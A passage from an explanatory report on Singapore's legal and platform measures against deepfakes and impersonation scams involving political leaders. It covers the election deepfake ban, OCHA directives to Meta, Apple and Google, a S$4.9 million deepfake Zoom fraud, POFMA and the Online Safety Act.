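Soon and colleagues are more concerned that voters failed to recognise the fakes they came across. That is possible, especially in private chats, which neither journalists nor officials can easily search. But a fake that reached many voters would probably have reached the candidate's own supporters too, and the candidate would have known at once that it was false. Poor detection could therefore more easily hide many fakes that each reached a few people than one that spread widely.

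Low demand for realistic fakes of candidates therefore seems the most likely main reason, though deterrence may have helped. ELD could make the reason clearer by publishing how many requests candidates made and how many the Returning Officer refused.

### Elections since 2025

The ban does not appear to have been tested a second time. Faishal Ibrahim, an MP for Marine Parade-Braddell Heights, resigned in July 2026, but the PAP's chairman, Desmond Lee, said there would be no by-election, according to CNA's *No by-election after Faishal exit, PAP to strengthen Marine Parade-Braddell Heights team* (2026). Ng (2026) explains in *No by-election will be called after Faishal’s resignation, says Desmond Lee* that no law requires a by-election in a constituency held by a team of MPs, as this one was, unless the whole team steps down. By-elections are rare, and the Elections Department's *Parliamentary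 By-Election Dates*, a dataset last updated in April 2025, has none after 2016. The parallel ban for presidential elections is also untested, since Singapore last elected a president in 2023, for a six-year term.

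## What protects people from fake leaders outside elections?

Outside elections, the most important law against deepfakes of ministers selling investments is the Online Criminal Harms Act 2023 (OCHA). It lets officials deal with such a video as part of a crime, so they don't need a special rule about deepfakes. An office within the police can order platforms to block particular scam content. If the office considers it "necessary or expedient" against certain offences, it can also issue an implementation directive, which requires a platform to put specified preventive measures in place.

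The police had reason to want the second power. Between June 2024, the month of Lee's warnings, and June 2025, they disrupted about 2,000 Facebook advertisements and accounts that used videos or images of senior office holders, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Issuance of Implementation Directive to Meta Under the Online Criminal Harms Act* (2025). That is about five a day, and scammers can replace an advertisement in minutes. Some of these advertisements and accounts used ordinary photographs, so the number of deepfakes was lower.

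### Orders to Facebook

The police issued the first directive under OCHA to Meta, Facebook's owner, in September 2025. Three more followed within about four months:

| Issued | Company | What it had to do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2025 | Meta | Use enhanced facial recognition against Facebook scams impersonating key office holders, and give priority to reports from users in Singapore | 30 September 2025 |
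| 24 November 2025 | Apple and Google (one directive each) | Stop message senders from posing as government agencies | 30 November 2025 |
| 27 January 2026 | Meta | Extend the September measures to all other office holders | 31 January 2026 |
| | | Extend them to people the police consider at high risk | 28 February 2026 |
| | | Use facial recognition to protect notable Facebook users in Singapore | 30 June 2026 |

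A company that disobeys without a reasonable excuse faces a fine of up to S$1 million, plus up to S$100,000 for each day the offence continues after conviction.

Facial recognition software turns a face into a set of numbers and compares them with reference pictures of known people. It has one advantage over deepfake detection for this task, which is that a fake is easier to match the more closely it resembles Lee. But a match shows only whose face is in the advertisement, so Meta still has to work out whether the advertisement is a scam, a news report or a genuine government message. Someone also has to keep reference pictures of everyone protected, which is more intrusive for private citizens with a big following than for ministers, whose photographs are already widely available.

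The software also protects only the people it has been set up to look for. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Issuance of Implementation Directive to Meta Under the Online Criminal Harms Act* (2026), the police saw fewer Facebook scams impersonating the listed office holders after the first directive, but scammers switched to people who were not on the list. The ministry gave no figures for either change, so it is unclear whether the total number of scams fell. The government has since expanded the high-risk group to include people whose impersonation has already led to a police report, but this helps them only after the first fake has been reported.

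The government does not appear to have said whether Meta complied. When Andre Low, an opposition MP, asked in October 2025, K. Shanmugam, the home affairs minister, replied that officials would assess this once Meta had submitted documents due on 31 October, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Whether Meta Complied with Implementation Directive* (2025). The government does not appear to have published that assessment, or to have said whether Meta met the June 2026 deadline. Meta probably did at least part of what the police wanted, because in August 2026 the police credited the directives to Apple, Google and Meta with helping to reduce some types of scam, as Chua (2026) reported in *Over $410m lost to scams in first half of 2026*. A month later Meta announced action against 3.7 million scam-linked pages and accounts in a partnership with the Singapore police, according to CNA's *Meta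 takes action against 3.7 million scam-linked 'shell pages' and accounts* (2026). That figure covers scam networks in general, so it does not show how well Meta protects office holders.

### Checking the advertiser

A platform can also check who is paying for an advertisement. Facebook at first verified only selected advertisers, as a trial. Reports of scam advertisements rose by 12% during the trial, in the second half of 2024, and Meta then told all its advertisers to verify their identities by the end of June 2025, according to Singapore Law Watch's *Facebook advertisers must verify their identities by end June*.

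In August 2026 the police went further with a code of practice for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. By 31 January 2027 the three platforms must check advertisers against government-issued records and refuse advertisements for financial services from firms without a Singapore licence (Chee, 2026, *Social media platforms must verify advertisers’ identities under new Singapore code*). Experts called the rules long overdue (Chee, 2026, *New moves tackling social media ads long overdue*).

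For a video like the one Lee denounced on 2 June 2024, the licence rule looks more useful than facial recognition. Facebook would only have to notice that an unlicensed advertiser was offering an investment, regardless of whose face appeared or whether the video was fake. A scammer might get around the rule by disguising the offer, for instance as a news story with a link to the sales pitch, so the code also directs platforms to look for links that hide their real destination.

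If a platform breaks the code, it first receives a notice to fix the breach. If it ignores the notice, it risks a fine of up to S$1 million. On 9 September 2026, Parliament passed a law that raises the maximum fine for breaching online harms orders to S$10 million (Sun, 2026, *Online account mules face jail under new anti-scam laws*). This weakens one of Teo's arguments for the S$1 million maximum for platforms under the election deepfake ban, which was that the amount matched other Singapore laws on online content.

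If the police suspect an account is being used for scams, the same law lets them order the platform to disable it. MPs worried about innocent users losing access, and the government promised a fair and swift review, according to CNA's *Anti-scam efforts* (2026).

### What the scam figures count

Police recorded 1,762 cases of scammers impersonating government officials in the first half of 2025, about triple the 589 in the first half of 2024. Biometric Update's *Singapore orders Meta to use facial recognition to stem scams* presents the first directive as a response to this rise. In the first half of 2026, victims lost S$90.8 million to these scams, more than to any other type except investment scams. Four in ten victims were aged 65 or over.

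Very little of this seems to involve deepfakes. Chua reported that 94% of the 2026 cases came through calls in which scammers posed as staff of banks, other financial institutions or telecoms companies, as well as local officials. Usually, a caller claiming to be from a bank asks about a suspicious card transaction. When the victim denies making it, the caller transfers them to a supposed police officer or financial regulator, who accuses them of a crime. The scammer doesn't need to clone a voice, because the victim doesn't know what the officer should sound like. Callers posing as immigration and Chinese officials used much the same method to take at least S$6.1 million in 72 cases in about seven months, according to *At least $6.1m lost to fake official scams since January* (Wong, 2026).

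The category may also leave out many of the deepfakes Lee complained about. Someone who lost money to a fake sales pitch using his likeness could well appear under investment scams, which cost victims S$169.8 million in the first half of 2026. Most of that money probably had nothing to do with ministers either. The new trend the police described involved scammers posing as the National University of Singapore and the online broker Moomoo. So neither total shows whether deepfakes of leaders are becoming more or less common.

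Scams overall have declined. Reported cases fell by more than 27% in 2025, and losses in the first half of 2026 were S$410.6 million, down from S$500.2 million a year earlier. The police said cases on online services fell faster in 2025, by 37%, and credited this to the codes of practice for messaging and e-commerce services that took effect in June 2024. The larger fall online is consistent with that explanation, though some scammers may have gone back to the telephone. Shanmugam was cautious about the 2025 decline, saying "it's really too early to tell" because AI was a new and powerful threat (Zaihan Mohamed Yusof, 2026, *Internet-enabled scams and AI pose challenges, Shanmugam says at MHA scholarship event*).

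### The fake meeting with Lawrence Wong

In the costliest known Singapore case of this kind, the scammers contacted their victim directly instead of advertising. The Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Scams Involving The Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026) describes how they sent a businessman a WhatsApp message with the profile photo of Wong Hong Kuan, the Secretary to the Cabinet, telling him to attend a meeting with the prime minister. They then emailed him from a free Proton account to ask for urgent funding connected with the situation in the Strait of Hormuz. The email included a letter of guarantee with the prime minister's signature, which promised that the government would repay him within 15 business days. He also signed a non-disclosure agreement.

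The Zoom meeting that followed seemed to include Prime Minister Wong, President Tharman, another Singapore minister, Canada's foreign minister and representatives of the investment firm BlackRock. Someone introduced the victim as one of the private-sector participants. Officials briefed the meeting on the strait, and the fake Wong ended it by acknowledging the victim's attendance. A scammer posing as a lawyer then persuaded him to pay, and he sent at least S$4.9 million to a company's bank account in several transfers. He learned it was a scam when he contacted the real Secretary to the Cabinet on 14 May 2026.

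The police had warned the public about such scams on 6 May, and on 9 May they charged three people with SIM card offences linked to earlier cases. The scammers seemed to choose business people who had dealt with officials before and would find a message from the cabinet secretary unexpected but plausible. *Southeast Asia's scammers' new disguise?* (Beltran, 2026) places the case among other fakes of the region's leaders.

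Even perfect screening of Facebook advertisements would not have prevented this scam, because the scammers reached the victim through WhatsApp, email, Zoom and a bank. The directives to Meta covered only Facebook. Nobody else could report the video, because only the victim saw it, and he had promised to keep quiet. By contrast, thousands of people may see a fake advertisement, and one of them may recognise it as fake.

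A second code from August 2026 addresses the problem more directly. It covers WhatsApp, Telegram, WeChat, iMessage, FaceTime, Google's messaging service and Google Meet, according to AsiaOne's *Combatting scams* (2026). These services had until 30 September to stop accounts from using names or profile pictures to pose as officials. By 31 January 2027 they must also warn users about unknown or suspicious accounts, for example by showing an account's country and creation date. The rule on profile pictures is aimed at the kind of message that began this fraud, but the code's list of services does not include Zoom or email.

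Banks and companies can still stop a fraud like this at the payment stage. Victor Keong, the lecturer who doubted that people can spot fakes in a tense live call, suggested that companies require two people to approve large or unusual transfers. He also advised businesspeople who deal with the government to keep a verified list of official contacts, according to Shin Min Daily News' *Police release deepfake video footage* (2026). A call to a number on such a list would probably have prevented the S$4.9 million loss.

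### Text messages and ScamShield

The directives to Apple and Google deal with a simpler kind of impersonation, in which scammers send messages under a government agency's name. Since July 2024 government agencies have sent text messages under the name "gov.sg", which other SMS senders cannot use. That protection did not cover iMessage and Google Messages, where a scammer's message can appear alongside genuine texts. The directives required the companies to block or filter accounts using names that imitate government agencies, and to make an unknown sender's profile name less prominent than the phone number. Both companies said they would comply, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Issuance of Implementation Directives to Apple and Google* (2025).

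The ministry's main evidence was more than 120 cases in which scammers had impersonated SingPost, the postal company, so the order's protection of government names was largely a precaution. The order does nothing about faked faces or voices, but it makes official texts easier to trust, which helps anyone check whether a strange request is real.

The government offers ScamShield for such checks. Its app helps block scam calls and texts, and people can use the app or website to check phone numbers, messages and links. A suspicious phone number or link is easier to check than a face because it can be compared with a list of known scams. People can also call the 1799 helpline at any hour to describe the request and get an opinion from someone who isn't under pressure.

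The official method for checking suspect videos, which the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore introduced in March 2024, is to assess the message, analyse the sound and picture, and authenticate the content with tools. The last step was the weakest at the time because detection tools for ordinary consumers were "still nascent". The agency also suggested that people ask a caller about something only the two of them know. That works when the caller claims to be a relative, but few people know the prime minister well enough to test a caller claiming to be him.

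The police now add that no official will transfer a call to the police or another official. This is a good rule because the usual telephone scam involves almost exactly this kind of transfer, and people can apply it without judging whether a voice is real.

### Political fakes with nothing to sell

The videos in Lee's second warning didn't ask for money, so licence checks and ScamShield would have done little about them. The main law for such fakes is POFMA, the 2019 law on online falsehoods. A minister can use it if someone has communicated a false statement of fact in Singapore and the minister thinks action is in the public interest. Whether Lee expressed the views in such a video is a matter of fact, even if the views themselves are opinions. The Act's list of public interests includes Singapore's friendly relations with other countries, which fits a fake about China and the Philippines.

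The minister can order a correction to appear with the video, or order the person who posted it to take it down. If that fails, internet providers may have to block it. In a reply to Parliament, MDDI (2026) confirmed that the government can use POFMA to correct AI-generated falsehoods and to act against coordinated fake accounts.

Viewers may ignore the text of a correction notice, just as they may ignore a warning shared with a fake. Blocking avoids that problem but works only in Singapore, so viewers in Manila or Beijing could still watch. TikTok may have done more for Singapore's reputation abroad by removing the videos under its own rules than a POFMA order could have.

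The number of videos also makes them hard to correct. CNA found hundreds of TikTok videos with AI-generated women in July 2026, which averaged about 6,000 views each, far fewer than either fake of Lee. A minister who corrected them one by one would draw attention to clips that few people had seen, but ignoring them would leave the false claims unanswered. One advantage of POFMA over the election ban and facial recognition is that it applies to the false claim, whether the presenter is a real politician or an invented woman.

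The other laws MDDI listed are narrower. The media regulator can make platforms block "egregious" content, but a calm fake of Lee discussing diplomacy probably doesn't qualify. The foreign interference law covers hostile information campaigns, but officials would have to link the video to such a campaign, and nobody has publicly identified the makers of the 2024 fakes.

It is unclear whether the government issued the code of practice on manipulated content that Teo had planned for 2025. MDDI's March 2026 reply did not mention the code, but it also left out OCHA, so the omission is weak evidence that the code was never issued. The August 2026 codes deal with scams, so they are not a substitute.

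### Ministers as judges of what is fake

The Workers' Party voted against POFMA in 2019, partly because it wanted the courts, not ministers, to decide what is false. The government answered that falsehoods spread too fast to wait for a court ruling, and that anyone who receives an order can appeal to the High Court. Recipients must obey the order while they appeal.

Deepfakes make both arguments stronger. A convincing fake can reach a large audience in a day, long before a court could hear a case. But the minister may be the person in the video, or a colleague of that person. This helps if the video is fake, because Wong knows better than any judge what he said. If an embarrassing recording is real, though, the same minister has a motive to call it fake. A court could correct that later, but by then the recording might no longer matter. A candidate who makes a false declaration under the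 election ban can be penalised, but POFMA has no matching penalty for a minister. The law's design creates this risk, though ministers are not known to have acted this way. Publishing the technical evidence with each order about a deepfake would reduce the risk.

### Help for the person in the video

A newer law, the Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act, gives the person in the video a way to act. Passed by Parliament in November 2025, it provides for an Online Safety Commission that can give orders to platforms, group administrators and the people who post harmful content. The Act covers 13 types of harm, including online impersonation and abuse using inauthentic material, such as deepfakes. Teo (2025) told Parliament in *Second Reading Opening Speech By Minister Josephine Teo* that the commission would start with the most common and severe harms and add the rest in stages. The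 first stage was to cover harassment, stalking, doxxing (publishing someone's personal details to harm them) and sexual images of adults or children, so many victims of impersonation would have to wait.

Teo cited a study by the media regulator that found platforms took about five days or more to act on valid reports of harm. The commission can order a takedown, or make a platform show the victim's reply next to the offending post. Victims can also sue the person responsible, and the commission can help them find out who that is. A platform becomes liable only after it receives a proper notice.

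Tong (2025) confirmed in *Closing Speech by Minister for Law and Second Minister for Home Affairs* that the Government cannot use the Act. A ministry, for example, could not file a complaint about a fake that embarrassed Singapore abroad. Lee could presumably complain as an individual, and so could Halimah Yacob, whom the election ban did not protect.

Elysa Chen, an MP, warned that platforms might remove too much to be safe. Tong answered that the Act leaves people free to express opinions, including about government policy, and that each harm has a defined threshold. He also said it was "not a bad thing" if platforms paused to think before leaving something up. That is fair for sexual images, where a wrong removal does little harm, but less reassuring for political satire. A platform that deletes a lawful parody of a minister loses almost nothing, while one that keeps an unlawful fake may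 have to pay damages.

Another MP, Henry Kwek, pointed out that anonymous offenders may abandon their accounts when a platform asks who they are. Tong accepted that this would happen in some cases. He thought the alternative, making platforms collect every user's identity in advance, would be too great a burden on the many people who do no harm. In those cases the commission can still have the content removed, but the victim will have nobody to sue.
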